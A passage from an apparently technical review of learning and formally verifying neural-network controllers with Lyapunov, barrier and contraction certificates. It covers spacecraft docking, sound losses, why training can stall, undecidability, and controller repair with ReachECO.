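*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to a controller that had first learned by trial and error in a simulator. The controller steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft in a plane, with thrusts of up to 1 newton in each direction. The spacecraft must enter a square with 0.7-metre sides around another craft and obey a speed limit that rises with distance, like the one in the docking benchmark that no competition tool solved. The state consists of two positions and two velocities.

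One certificate covers both reaching the goal and staying safe. With the values that Mandal and colleagues chose, the conditions are

- $V(x) \le 1$ at every allowed start;
- $V(x) \ge 1.00001$ at every unsafe state;
- $V(C(x)) \le V(x) - 10^{-7}$ whenever $V(x) \le 1$ and $x$ is not in the goal.

$V$ starts at 1 or below and then only falls, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. $V$ also has a lower bound, so it can't keep falling by $10^{-7}$ per step, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. If $V$ is never negative, the conditions guarantee only that this happens within 10 million steps, whereas the better controllers docked after 50 to 60 steps in simulation.

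Mandal and colleagues kept the networks small to keep verification feasible. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate had two of 30. They also fixed the value of $V$ by hand on the goal and on the unsafe states, a technique they call filtering. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so training has to satisfy only the other two. The training loss required $V$ to fall by $10^{-4}$ per step, a thousand times the decrease the verifier required.

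The verifier was Marabou, which is sound and complete for a single pass through a ReLU network. That is enough because the conditions concern one step of the loop, and over one step this plant is linear in the state and the thrusts. Straight-line bounds replaced the curved speed limit. Each setting had five attempts of up to 12 hours each.

| Allowed starting positions | Certificates in the chain | Attempts verified | Mean rounds |
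|---|---|---|---|
| within 2 m on each axis | 1 | 5 of 5 | 4.8 |
| within 3 m | 1 | 2 of 5 | 2.5 |
| within 4 m | 1 | 0 of 5 | |
| within 4 m | 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 |
| within 11 m | 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 |

Without filtering, only one attempt at any size succeeded. In the rows with several certificates, one controller brings the spacecraft from a larger square into the region that the previous certificate covers, and the previous controller then takes over. The success rates and rounds in those rows are for the last stage of the chain. The longest chain took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest successful attempt at each stage.

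A loss of zero is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. In the 2-metre setting, the five attempts took 24 rounds in total. In every round, training continued until the loss was zero, but Marabou still found a violation in 19 of the 24.

### Later verifiers and certificates

Marabou needs a piecewise-linear plant. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, also accepts sines, products, exponentials and other common functions, so it can check a condition that combines a nonlinear plant, a controller and a certificate. Before bounding and splitting boxes, it runs a gradient search for a state that violates the condition and stops if it finds one. It usually splits a box along the axis that contributes most to the looseness of the bound. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

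The tutorial also shows how to rule out rollouts that leave the box. The verifier checks that every state in the box with $V(x) < \rho$, for a chosen level $\rho$, has a sufficient fall in $V$ and a next state inside the box. A rollout that starts from such a state then stays in the box with $V$ below $\rho$ and converges. States with $V(x) \ge \rho$ are exempt because the corners of the box may lie outside the region of attraction, so even a good certificate often fails a check that requires $V$ to fall throughout the box.

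Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, reduced what the verifier has to check. Some of their certificates are zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever the weights are, so only the decrease condition remains. One design, the PLNet, is

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2,$$

where the network $G$ stretches every distance by a factor between two chosen constants, such as 0.5 and 2. $V$ then always lies between two multiples of $\|x\|^2$.

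Joint training from random weights often fails, so they first trained the controller to imitate a standard linear design and then fitted a certificate to it. After that, they trained both networks together and called the verifier, which solves an optimisation problem on each cell of the domain. They tested six kinds of certificate on two plants with two state variables each, with five runs per combination and a limit of 15 minutes. Of the 60 runs, 59 succeeded. The table shows the mean number of verification rounds for five of the six kinds.

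| Certificate | Positive by design | Pendulum | Path tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary network plus a distance term | yes | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Convex network plus a distance term | yes | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| PLNet | yes | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Quadratic function | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Being positive by design evidently doesn't by itself reduce the number of rounds, since the ordinary network with a distance term needed the most. The PLNet and the quadratic function also have an upper bound that grows with the square of the distance, which may be why they needed fewer. On the pendulum, the PLNet certified more than twice the area that the quadratic function did. On path tracking, the quadratic function had the larger verified region by a similar factor, after Ledesma Martin and Pauli had extended the region as far as they could.

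### The margin between samples

A simpler kind of verifier checks only a grid of states, but requires more than zero at each of them. It needs a Lipschitz bound $L$ on $h$, meaning that $h$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two states. It also needs the covering radius $r$, the greatest distance from any state in the domain to the nearest grid point. If $x_i$ is the grid point nearest to $x$, then

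$$h(x) \le h(x_i) + Lr.$$

So if $h(x_i) \le -Lr$ at every grid point, $h$ is at most 0 everywhere, and a finite number of checks proves this for infinitely many states.

Suppose $L = 10$ and the domain is the interval from 0 to 1, with samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Then $r = 0.05$, and the verifier requires $h \le -0.5$ at every sample. The learner used a training margin of only 0.1. Consider two candidates it might produce:

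$$h_A(x) = 0.3\sin^2(10\pi x) - 0.1, \qquad h_B(x) = -0.3\sin^2(10\pi x) - 0.3.$$

Neither has a slope steeper than 9.5, so $L = 10$ is a valid bound for both.

| | At the samples | Halfway between | Sampled loss | Condition holds everywhere | Passes the grid check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | $-0.1$ | $0.2$ | 0 | no | no |
| Candidate B | $-0.3$ | $-0.6$ | 0 | yes | no |

The sampled loss is zero for both A and B, although A violates the condition between every pair of samples. The grid check correctly rejects A but also rejects B.

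The bound $L$ must be proven, because an estimate from samples could miss a steep stretch between them, which the margin is meant to cover. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances, so the whole network respects a Lipschitz constant chosen in advance. They also derive bounds on the network's second and third derivatives. With these, a verifier can account for the function's curvature inside a box instead of assuming the steepest slope throughout, which gives tighter bounds.

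A finer grid also reduces the required margin. With $r = 0.01$ in the example, the margin falls to 0.1 and B passes. But a grid five times finer has $5^n$ times as many points in $n$ dimensions.

### Valid but never certified

Candidate B would never leave the counterexample-guided loop. Its worst value anywhere in the domain is $-0.3$, which meets the $-0.1$ that training requires but not the $-0.5$ that the verifier requires. Its loss is therefore zero at every state, not only at the samples, so the loss and its gradient stay at zero whatever states the verifier adds. Training leaves the candidate unchanged, and the verifier rejects it again. Candidate A can still improve, because a new state between two samples may have a positive loss.

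Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, analyses this stall. The certificates are contraction metrics, which prove that neighbouring trajectories draw together. Such a metric assigns to each state a matrix $M(x)$ that defines how to measure small distances there. For a system $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and a required rate $\lambda$, the matrix

$$\dot{M} + A^{\top}M + MA + 2\lambda M$$

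must have no positive eigenvalue at any state, where $A$ contains the partial derivatives of $f$ and $\dot{M}$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. The systems have no separate controller. The training problem is the same as before, though, with $h(x)$ as the largest eigenvalue.

Preciado proves that training can stall whenever the training margin $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $Lr$. A candidate that fails the grid check still has zero loss on every data set if its worst value lies strictly between $-Lr$ and $-\varepsilon$. An optimiser with no leftover momentum will then never change the candidate.

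Raising the training margin above $Lr$ after each rejection can also fail, because multiplying a certificate by a constant multiplies both $h$ and $L$. Suppose the learner has to bring candidate B to a margin of 0.65, which is 1.3 times the required 0.5. Tripling B is enough, since its worst value becomes $-0.9$, but this also raises $L$ to 30, so the margin required for verification becomes 1.5. Tripling B again gives a worst value of $-2.7$ and a required margin of 4.5. The learner can keep meeting each new training margin this way without bringing the certificate closer to passing.

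Preciado proves that this chase can continue forever if the initial candidate is valid throughout the domain, the bound $L$ scales with the candidate, and the family of candidates contains every enlarged copy. The theorem does not show that an optimiser will take this path. The metrics in the main experiments also have a fixed minimum size, so they generally don't meet the last assumption. Dividing $h$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$ prevents the problem, because scaling the candidate then leaves the result unchanged.

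### What happened in the experiments

The main test uses a polynomial system with two state variables and a metric with nine trainable numbers, and is run from 20 random starts. All the runs in the table use the normalised $h$. "Diverged" means the bound $L$ grew more than a hundredfold without certification.

| Grid | Training margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
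| 121 × 121 | raised above $Lr$ | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | fixed at 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,001 × 2,001 | raised above $Lr$ | 19 | 0 | 1 |

On the coarse grid, raising the margin made runs diverge instead of stalling, and $L$ grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. These runs were normalised, so the growth came from changes in the metric's shape, not its scale. On the fine grid, neither remedy increased the number of certifications. Without normalisation, all 20 runs succeeded, whether the margin was fixed or raised.

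The fine grid is a weak test of the remedies, because it had already removed the problem they address. In the certified runs with a raised margin, $Lr$ was between 0.005 and 0.038, less than the fixed training margin of 0.05. In the runs without normalisation, the rule for raising the margin never took effect. So the experiments give no reason to expect either remedy to produce more certificates, but they do not show that the remedies are useless where stalls occur.

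A better check did help. Preciado rechecked three metrics that had passed on the fine grid, without training them further. All three failed on the 121-point grid and passed after the spacing was halved two, three and four times. A verifier that splits boxes only where necessary certified the same three metrics with 47 to 121 boxes, in about a tenth of a second or less, while the grid check took about three seconds for each.

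Finer grids soon take too much computation to check. If the ratio of the achieved margin to $L$ stayed as it was in two dimensions, a grid would need about 250,000 points in two dimensions and 240 billion in four. Neural networks tend to need even finer grids because their proven Lipschitz bounds are larger. When a small neural network replaced the nine-number metric, the median $L$ among certified runs rose from 8.6 to 413, and only 13 of 20 runs succeeded even on a grid of 64 million points.

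A second test, on a model of two coupled power generators, compared training with and without the verifier's counterexamples. Both versions certified all 20 runs on the smallest domain and none on two larger ones. When the verifier was then allowed 65,535 boxes instead of 8,191, it certified two more of the metrics trained with counterexamples, with no retraining. Mandal and colleagues compared kinds of certificate but did not compare training with and without counterexamples, so their results do not show how much adding counterexamples contributed.

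Preciado also found constant matrices by hand that satisfy the conditions on the polynomial system and on the smallest generator domain, so those two cases did not need training.

### When the loop is certain to finish

Preciado also gives conditions under which the loop must end with a certificate. The grid is fixed and finite, the arithmetic is exact, and the following assumptions hold:

- One number $\bar{L}$ is a valid Lipschitz bound for every candidate in the family.
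- The training margin is fixed and is at least $\bar{L}r$.
- Some candidate in the family meets this margin at every state that may enter the data.
- The learner always returns a candidate that meets the margin at every state collected so far, including before the first check.
- Whenever the verifier rejects a candidate, it returns at least one grid point that truly violates the verifier's requirement.

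Every grid point already in the data satisfies the training margin and therefore the verifier's requirement, so any violating point the verifier returns must be new. The grid has finitely many points, so the rejections must stop.

For the fine grid above, this argument gives a bound of about four million rounds. The assumption about the learner is also unrealistic, because gradient descent with a limited number of steps can end with the loss above zero even when a suitable candidate exists. If the parameters stay within a fixed range, one can compute a suitable $\bar{L}$, but it may be so large that no candidate in the family meets the resulting margin. With rounded arithmetic, the verifier may return a point that is already in the data, and then the bound on the number of rounds no longer holds.

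### From the model to the real plant

A certificate that passes every check still applies only to the model of the plant, but a margin can cover some of the model's error. Suppose the real next state is always within a distance $\delta$ of the predicted one, and $V$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then the real value of $V$ after the step exceeds the predicted value by at most $K\delta$. If $V$ falls by at least $\eta$ in the model and $\eta > K\delta$, it also falls in the real plant.

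For the halving loop with $V(x) = x^2$, an unmodelled push of 0.1 at every step is harmless far from the target. Between 1 and 2, $V$ falls by at least 0.75 on the model, and the push reduces that fall by at most 0.21. Close to the target, the fall is too small to offset the push, so the real loop $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.1$ settles at 0.2 instead of 0. The actuator that is five times too strong causes an error too large for any such margin to cover, since at $x = 2$ it puts the next state 4 units from the prediction.

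Contraction metrics need more, because they compare neighbouring trajectories. An error that varies from place to place can drive two trajectories apart even if it is small everywhere. Let the true system be $\dot{x} = f(x) + d(x)$, where the error $d$ has size at most $\delta_0$ and its matrix of partial derivatives has norm at most $\delta_1$. Preciado proves that a metric certified on the model with margin $\eta$ is also valid for the true system if

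$$\eta > \mu\,\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1.$$

Here $b$ is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of $M$, and $\mu$ bounds how fast $M$ changes with the state. The first term allows for the change in $M$ when the state moves in a slightly different direction. The second allows for the change in $A$, which appears twice in the condition. As with other certificates on a box, the conclusion covers trajectories only while they stay inside the box.

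To test this, Preciado fitted a model to 300 points from 12 noiseless trajectories of the polynomial system and certified a metric for the fitted model with $\eta = 0.005$. The two error terms were 0.0006 and 0.0041, so the certificate carried over to the polynomial system with about 5 per cent of its margin left.

The fitted model matched its training targets to about 14 decimal places. But those targets were approximate velocities, computed from positions a short time apart, and the model differed from the true system by up to about 0.0005. Preciado could bound this difference over the whole box only because the true equations were known. For a real plant, a small fitting error at the measured points does not give $\delta_0$ or $\delta_1$, just as zero loss at the sampled states does not prove that a certificate is valid.

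Wei and colleagues build the allowance into training instead. They assume a known limit on the size of the disturbance at each state, and their loss requires $V$ to fall even when the disturbance pushes in the worst direction. They need no bound on how the disturbance varies from state to state. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, since the state eventually enters a region around the target and stays there but need not converge to the target. The limit on the disturbance has to come from knowledge of the plant, because training on the model cannot supply it.

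## What it means when training stops with the loss above zero

A loss of zero on sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. A sound loss covers whole sets of states, so when it reaches zero the certificate is valid and training can end without a separate verifier. A positive loss is harder to interpret because it can come from an unsafe closed loop, a poor certificate for a safe one, or the way the program bounds the loss.

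### A sound loss by hand

A sound loss penalises the worst value that a certificate condition might have anywhere in a set of states. The exact worst value is usually too hard to find, so a program computes an enclosure of the possible values, as a sound verifier does, and penalises the worst end of that enclosure.

Take the halving loop again, with $V(x) = x^2$, the states between 1 and 4, and the requirement that $V$ fall by at least 0.01 per step. On these states, $V(C(x)) = 0.25x^2$ lies between 0.25 and 4, and $V(x)$ lies between 1 and 16. A program that bounds the two separately can conclude only that $V(C(x)) - V(x)$ is at most $4 - 1 = 3$, so the sound loss is 3.01. The true change is $-0.75x^2$, which is never above $-0.75$. Splitting the interval into equal pieces and adding up their losses gives the following:

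| Pieces | Largest upper bound on the change in $V$ | Sound loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 4 | $-0.23$ | 0 |

The certificate is the same in all three rows, and it is valid in all three.

If we train $V(x) = ax^2$ with $a \ge 0$ on the single piece, the loss is $3a + 0.01$, so gradient descent shrinks $a$ to 0 and stops at a loss of 0.01. The function is then zero everywhere and proves nothing, although its loss is far lower than that of the valid certificate. The size of a positive sound loss is therefore a poor guide to how close a candidate is to being valid.

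### Set-based training

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train barrier certificates with a sound loss in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. Their systems run in continuous time and have no separate controller, but a plant with a fixed controller can be written in the same form, $\dot{x} = f(x)$. Their signs are opposite to those of the barrier certificates above, so $B$ must be positive on the unsafe states and at most 0 on the starting states. Wherever $B(x) = 0$, $B$ must be decreasing along the trajectory, so no trajectory can cross into the region where $B$ is positive.

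The loss has one term for each condition:

- $\max(0,\ \varepsilon - \text{lower bound of } B)$ on the unsafe set;
- $\max(0,\ \text{upper bound of } B)$ on the starting set;
- $\max(0,\ \varepsilon + \text{upper bound of } \dot{B})$ on each piece of a collection that covers all the states where $B$ is 0, added up over the pieces.

The bounds come from passing zonotopes, which are projections of higher-dimensional cubes, through the network layer by layer. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but the output of a nonlinear layer has to be enclosed in one.

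The surface where $B$ is 0 moves whenever the weights change, so the program must find it again in every epoch. It splits the state space into pieces, discards those on which $B$ provably has no zero, and repeats this on the rest. Unlike the samples in Peruffo and colleagues' loss, the remaining pieces are certain to cover the surface.

In each epoch, the algorithm computes the three loss terms and adjusts the weights, and it stops only when the terms sum to zero. On an unsafe system it would run forever, because a loss of zero would prove the system safe.

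The main test covers 13 systems with 2 to 9 state variables, each trained from ten random sets of starting weights. Set-based training brought the loss to zero in all 130 runs, with average times per system of 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, which alternates between training and verification, succeeded in 7 of 10 runs on a linear system with six variables and 8 of 10 on one with eight, where it averaged 48 seconds and set-based training averaged 1. FOSSIL was faster on a system called Exponential, averaging 0.1 seconds compared with 19. Two other tools failed every run on several systems because they accept only polynomial equations or only one starting set and one unsafe set, so those failures are unrelated to the systems' safety.

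The perfect score also depends on the settings. Kranzlmüller and colleagues chose the network, the learning rate and the splitting scheme separately for each system. When they varied these choices, many runs ended with a positive loss on systems that other runs had proved safe.

### Forty failed runs on a safe system

They varied the network and the splitting scheme on three of the systems. The smallest network has a single linear layer, so it can represent only affine functions, whose zero set is a straight line or a flat plane. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten on the Exponential system.

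| Splitting scheme | Affine network | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 8 splits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 rounds of 4 splits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 rounds of 8 splits | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 rounds of 2 splits | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The affine network's loss did not reach zero within 10,000 epochs, but the larger networks certified the same system, so the positive loss was not evidence against the system.

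Kranzlmüller and colleagues take the result as a sign that the affine network is not expressive enough. A short calculation shows that this cannot be the reason. The system is

$$\dot{x}_1 = e^{-x_1} + x_2 - 1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -\sin^2 x_1,$$

with both variables between $-2$ and 2. At the start both lie between $-0.9$ and $-0.1$, and a state is unsafe if both lie between 0.4 and 1. Consider the affine function

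$$B(x) = x_1 + 10x_2 + 1.$$

It is at most $-0.1$ on the starting states and at least 5.4 on the unsafe ones. On the line where $B$ is 0, $x_2 = -(1 + x_1)/10$, and so

$$\dot{B} = e^{-x_1} - 1.1 - 0.1x_1 - 10\sin^2 x_1.$$

The largest value of this expression for $x_1$ between $-2$ and 2 is about $-0.07$. All three conditions hold, so the affine network can represent a valid certificate. In the 40 failures, either the optimiser missed such certificates or the enclosures were too loose to confirm them. Computing the sound loss with the three weights set to 1, 10 and 1 (or a multiple, to meet the required $\varepsilon$) would show whether the enclosures can confirm this certificate.

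The network with two hidden layers gives clearer evidence about the enclosure. Increasing only the number of splits per round, from 4 to 8, raised its successes from 0 to 9 out of 10 runs. The one run that still failed differed from the other nine only in its random starting weights.

A larger network can also succeed less often. On a linear system with four variables, the affine network succeeded in every run with every splitting scheme, while the other two succeeded in 3 to 9 runs out of 10. With one scheme, the largest network succeeded three times, after 7,531 epochs on average. That is close enough to the limit of 10,000 that some of the seven failed runs may have needed only more epochs.

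### Telling the causes apart

A positive final loss has at least five possible causes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Cause | Conclusive evidence |
|---|---|
| The loop violates the requirement | A rollout that enters the unsafe set, with rounding errors ruled out |
| The network class contains no certificate | A proof that no choice of weights can satisfy the conditions |
| The optimiser missed a certificate | Another run reaches zero with the same network and enclosure |
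| The enclosure is too loose | The same weights give zero with a tighter enclosure |
| The budget ran out | The same run reaches zero when continued |

The evidence in the last three rows is available only after a success, so until then an engineer has to rely on hints. One useful test is to search the pieces that contribute to the loss for a state that actually violates the condition. If the search finds one, a tighter enclosure cannot make this candidate pass, and the weights have to change. If a thorough search finds none, the enclosure is more likely to be the problem.

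We can sometimes prove easily that a class is too small. The halving loop with starting states $|x| \le 2$ and unsafe states $|x| \ge 3$ is an example. Under the original sign convention, $B$ must be non-negative on the starting states and negative on the unsafe states. If $B$ is affine, its value at 0 is the average of its values at $-2$ and $2$, so $B(0) \ge 0$. But $B(0)$ is also the average of $B(-3)$ and $B(3)$, so $B(0) < 0$. The conditions at these four states therefore rule out every affine barrier, and training an affine $B$ cannot bring the loss to zero, even though $4 - x^2$ proves the loop safe.

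The same kind of proof works for a larger family. If the controller is fixed and $V$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the Lyapunov conditions at finitely many samples are linear inequalities in the weights. A linear program can decide whether any weights satisfy them. If none do, this rules out the whole family, even though the test used only samples. For a neural network, the inequalities are not linear in the weights, and a failed search by gradient descent does not prove that no weights satisfy them.

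A positive loss can still be some evidence that a loop is unsafe, depending on how often the method fails on safe loops. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 similar loops are unsafe. The sound loss stays positive on all 10. If the method also fails on a tenth of the 990 safe loops, there are 109 failures in total, and a failure raises the probability that a loop is unsafe from 1 to about 9 per cent. If the method fails on every safe loop, as the affine network did in all 40 runs on Exponential, a failure leaves the probability at 1 per cent. Few engineers know the failure rate on safe loops for their own kind of system. They cannot assume the rate of zero that Kranzlmüller and colleagues found, because that came from 13 small systems with settings tuned to each one.

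### Why no one can say in advance how large a certificate must be

A natural response to a positive loss is to keep trying larger networks. For many classes of system, undecidability implies that no formula can determine when to stop.

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) made this argument for polynomial Lyapunov functions in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, while Arnold's question was still open. For a given polynomial system and degree, an algorithm can decide whether a polynomial Lyapunov function of that degree exists. Suppose every stable system had a polynomial Lyapunov function, and a computable formula gave an upper bound on its degree. An algorithm could then decide stability by trying each degree up to the bound and declaring the system unstable if all of them failed.

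Every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function of a known algebraic type. But Shevchenko and colleagues proved that asymptotic stability is undecidable for these systems, so no computable formula can bound the degree of the Lyapunov function that each stable system needs.

Ahmadi and Parrilo had already shown that the number of variables and the degree of a system do not determine a bound on the degree of polynomial Lyapunov function it needs. They constructed a family of stable cubic systems with two variables in which the lowest possible degree of such a function is arbitrarily high. A search that tries only one high degree can also fail, because some homogeneous cubic systems have a homogeneous polynomial Lyapunov function of one degree but none of a certain higher degree.

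Outside the homogeneous class, a polynomial certificate may not exist at all. Ahmadi and Parrilo report a stable system with two variables, found with Miroslav Krstic, that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. It is the system

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2,$$

which Yarbrough and colleagues used as a test. The trajectory from $(k, k)$ passes through $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ on its way to the origin, so a Lyapunov function must be lower at the second point. A global Lyapunov function must also grow without limit far from the origin. If it is a polynomial, its value at the second point therefore grows at least in proportion to $e^{k-1}$, while its value at $(k, k)$ grows only like a power of $k$. For large $k$ the second value is higher, which is a contradiction. Training a polynomial to satisfy the conditions everywhere would always end with a positive loss, but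 the function $\ln(1 + x_1^2) + x_2^2$ proves that the system is stable.

### Safe loops with no certificate of any size

For safety, the conclusion is stronger. Consider the loops of Schilling and Zimmermann, which have a ReLU controller, a plant that copies the controller's output, and one known starting state. Write all ReLU networks with rational weights, of every size, in one endless list. Then do the following for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on:

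1. Run the loop for $k$ steps. If it has entered the unsafe set, answer "unsafe" and stop.
2. Check whether the $k$th network in the list is a barrier certificate for the loop. If it is, answer "safe" and stop.

An algorithm can carry out both steps exactly, because the loop and the candidate are piecewise linear. Its answers are always correct, and it eventually gives one for every unsafe loop. If every safe loop had a certificate in the list, the procedure would always stop, and safety would be decidable for these loops. Safety is undecidable for them, so some safe loops have no ReLU barrier certificate of any size. On such a loop, a sound loss for these certificates stays positive whatever the architecture, starting point or budget.

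Kranzlmüller and colleagues give the universal approximation theorem as a reason for using neural certificates. The theorem guarantees that networks can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region, but a safe loop may still have no neural certificate. It may have no continuous certificate at all, or every continuous certificate may satisfy the conditions so narrowly that even a tiny approximation error would violate them.

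The same reasoning rules out a general stopping rule. Suppose we could compute, for each loop, a number of epochs after which a positive loss meant that the loop was unsafe. Training for that long would decide safety, since a loss of zero proves the loop safe and a positive loss would prove it unsafe. Also using the gradients, the shape of the loss curve or the results of a thousand restarts would not help, because any computable rule that eventually returns a result for every loop is wrong about some of them. A rule that returns "unsafe" only after finding a violating rollout is never wrong, but for some safe loops it never returns a result.

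### Why undecidability does not explain a stalled run

All of this concerns searches over certificates of unlimited size. An ordinary training run fixes the architecture, and it is then often decidable whether some choice of weights satisfies the conditions.

In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) studied the basic version of the problem, in which a network has to fit a finite set of data points with a total error below some threshold. They proved that deciding whether suitable weights exist is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, in the sense that each problem can be efficiently translated into the other. Such problems are called ∃ℝ-complete. They are decidable, but at least as hard as NP-complete problems and probably harder. Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that this is why the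 standard techniques for large NP-complete problems, such as SAT solvers, seem to be of little use for training networks.

The problem is just as hard for small and ordinary networks. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) proves this for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, even with only two inputs and two outputs. The hard cases in the proof all require an error of exactly zero, so the result holds for any loss that is zero only when the network fits the data perfectly.

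A certificate has to satisfy its conditions at every state in a region, which adds "for all states" to the question. If the plant, controller and certificate are piecewise linear or polynomial, the question is still a statement about real numbers that an algorithm can decide, but the known algorithms would take far too long for a network of useful size.

With sigmoid or similar units, the answer is less clear. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) shows that the difficulty of training depends on the activation functions, because they appear in the equations the weights must satisfy. According to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), training may not even be decidable when those functions are not algebraic.

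When training a fixed piecewise-linear network stops with the loss above zero, either no suitable weights exist, or they exist but gradient descent failed to find them or the enclosure failed to confirm them. Undecidability is not the reason in any of these cases, but it becomes relevant when the engineer asks whether some larger network would succeed.

### Using what the failed run provides

The loss is a sum over pieces of the state space, so after a failed run the nonzero terms also show where the conditions are unproved. In the halving example with two pieces, the piece from 2.5 to 4 adds zero to the loss, and only the piece from 1 to 2.5 needs further splitting. If a piece contains a real violation, a rollout from there may show whether the controller fails or only the certificate does.

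When the unproved pieces lie near the edge of the region, it may be enough to certify a smaller one. Mandal and colleagues did this with their docking controller, which they could verify from 2 metres away but not, with a single certificate, from 4. For stability in continuous time there is often a fallback close to the target. Let $A$ be the matrix of the loop's linear part at the target, and solve

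$$A^{\top}P + PA = -I$$

for the symmetric matrix $P$. As Ahmadi and Parrilo note, this takes only ordinary linear algebra. If a solution exists and is positive definite, $V(x) = x^{\top}Px$ is a valid Lyapunov function on some region around the target. The region may be tiny, but the loop is then at least locally stable, whatever happened to the loss on the larger region.

Restarting training takes little compute. If each run has a 60 per cent chance of success, as the middle network seemed to have on Exponential, three independent runs all fail only 6 per cent of the time. A sound loss of zero is a proof no matter how many runs failed before it, so picking the best of many runs doesn't make the result look better than it is, as it usually would.

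Restarts also help to interpret failures. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023), a procedure that alternates between training and verification ran ten times on each benchmark, with new weights and new data each time. On one benchmark, it succeeded in five of the ten runs. Those five certificates prove that the requirement can be met for the systems they cover, so the five failures are not evidence that it was impossible to meet.

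### Repairing the controller

If the controller itself may be at fault, one option is to change it only where the proof fails. Kresse and colleagues published ReachECO, a procedure that does this, in November 2026. It involves no training loss, but it also starts from a controller that a sound verifier could not confirm.

ReachECO applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use networks that gradient descent can train but that are exactly equivalent to digital circuits. The action in every cell is therefore known exactly, and the verifier has to compute an enclosure only for the plant's motion.

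The verifier follows boxes of reachable states forward in time. When a box may lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for another action in that cell that provably avoids the danger.
2. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on. A car that is already too close to an obstacle cannot be saved by braking, so the repair has to come earlier.
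3. It collects the changes that the various failures require. Two failures may call for different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original controller.
4. It runs the verifier again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If no repair works even at the starting states, the procedure returns "unknown".

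Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model, either up to the chosen time limit or forever. They also prove that the procedure always ends, provided that there are finitely many cells and actions and the solver finds an assignment whenever one exists. Finally, if the procedure tries every action in the original set, it finds a certifiable controller whenever some assignment of those actions to the same cells would pass the same check. In that case, "unknown" means that no controller of this form can pass with these enclosures. This is much more informative than a training loss that has stopped falling, although a controller that the check rejects may still be safe.

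The exhaustive search is usually too slow, so the experiments used shorter lists of actions. The table shows the results for two of the three tasks.

| Controller | Test runs before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking 1 | no failures | 5 | 15 minutes |
| Docking 2 | no failures | none | 23 minutes |
| Docking 3 | 24 per cent failed | 3,309 | 65 minutes |
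| Car among obstacles | no failures in 1,000 | 39 | 42 seconds |

The test runs started in the region that the proof covers. The 3,309 cells are less than 0.001% of the cells in that controller.

Before the repair, the verifier could not certify the first and third docking controllers. One crashed or broke a rule in a quarter of its runs, but the other never failed in testing. The result for the car was even more ambiguous. The verifier found a possible collision after three steps, but the test runs almost never visited several of the cells that ReachECO then changed. Kresse and colleagues say that these cells may correspond to rare failures that the tests missed or to looseness in the enclosure. They do not determine which, and the repair made this unnecessary because the new controller is provably safe either way.

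The third task was cruise control behind another car. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that they stay safe for all time when they start from about 96 per cent of the states in which a collision is still avoidable. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU controllers for another 200,000 steps with a reward for meeting the safety requirement. None of them became safe in all test runs, and some lost much of their original performance.

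Prior knowledge about the plant makes repair much faster. For a smaller set of starting states, the cruise-control repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not keep track of states from which a collision is unavoidable, 29 seconds when it learned those states along the way, and 3 seconds when it knew all of them from the beginning. For the larger set of starting states, the search had to look 11 or more steps ahead unless it knew exactly which states make a collision unavoidable, and it was feasible only after Kresse and colleagues restricted the repairs to full braking. All three tasks have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name scaling to more variables as the most important open challenge.

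### How authors report these outcomes

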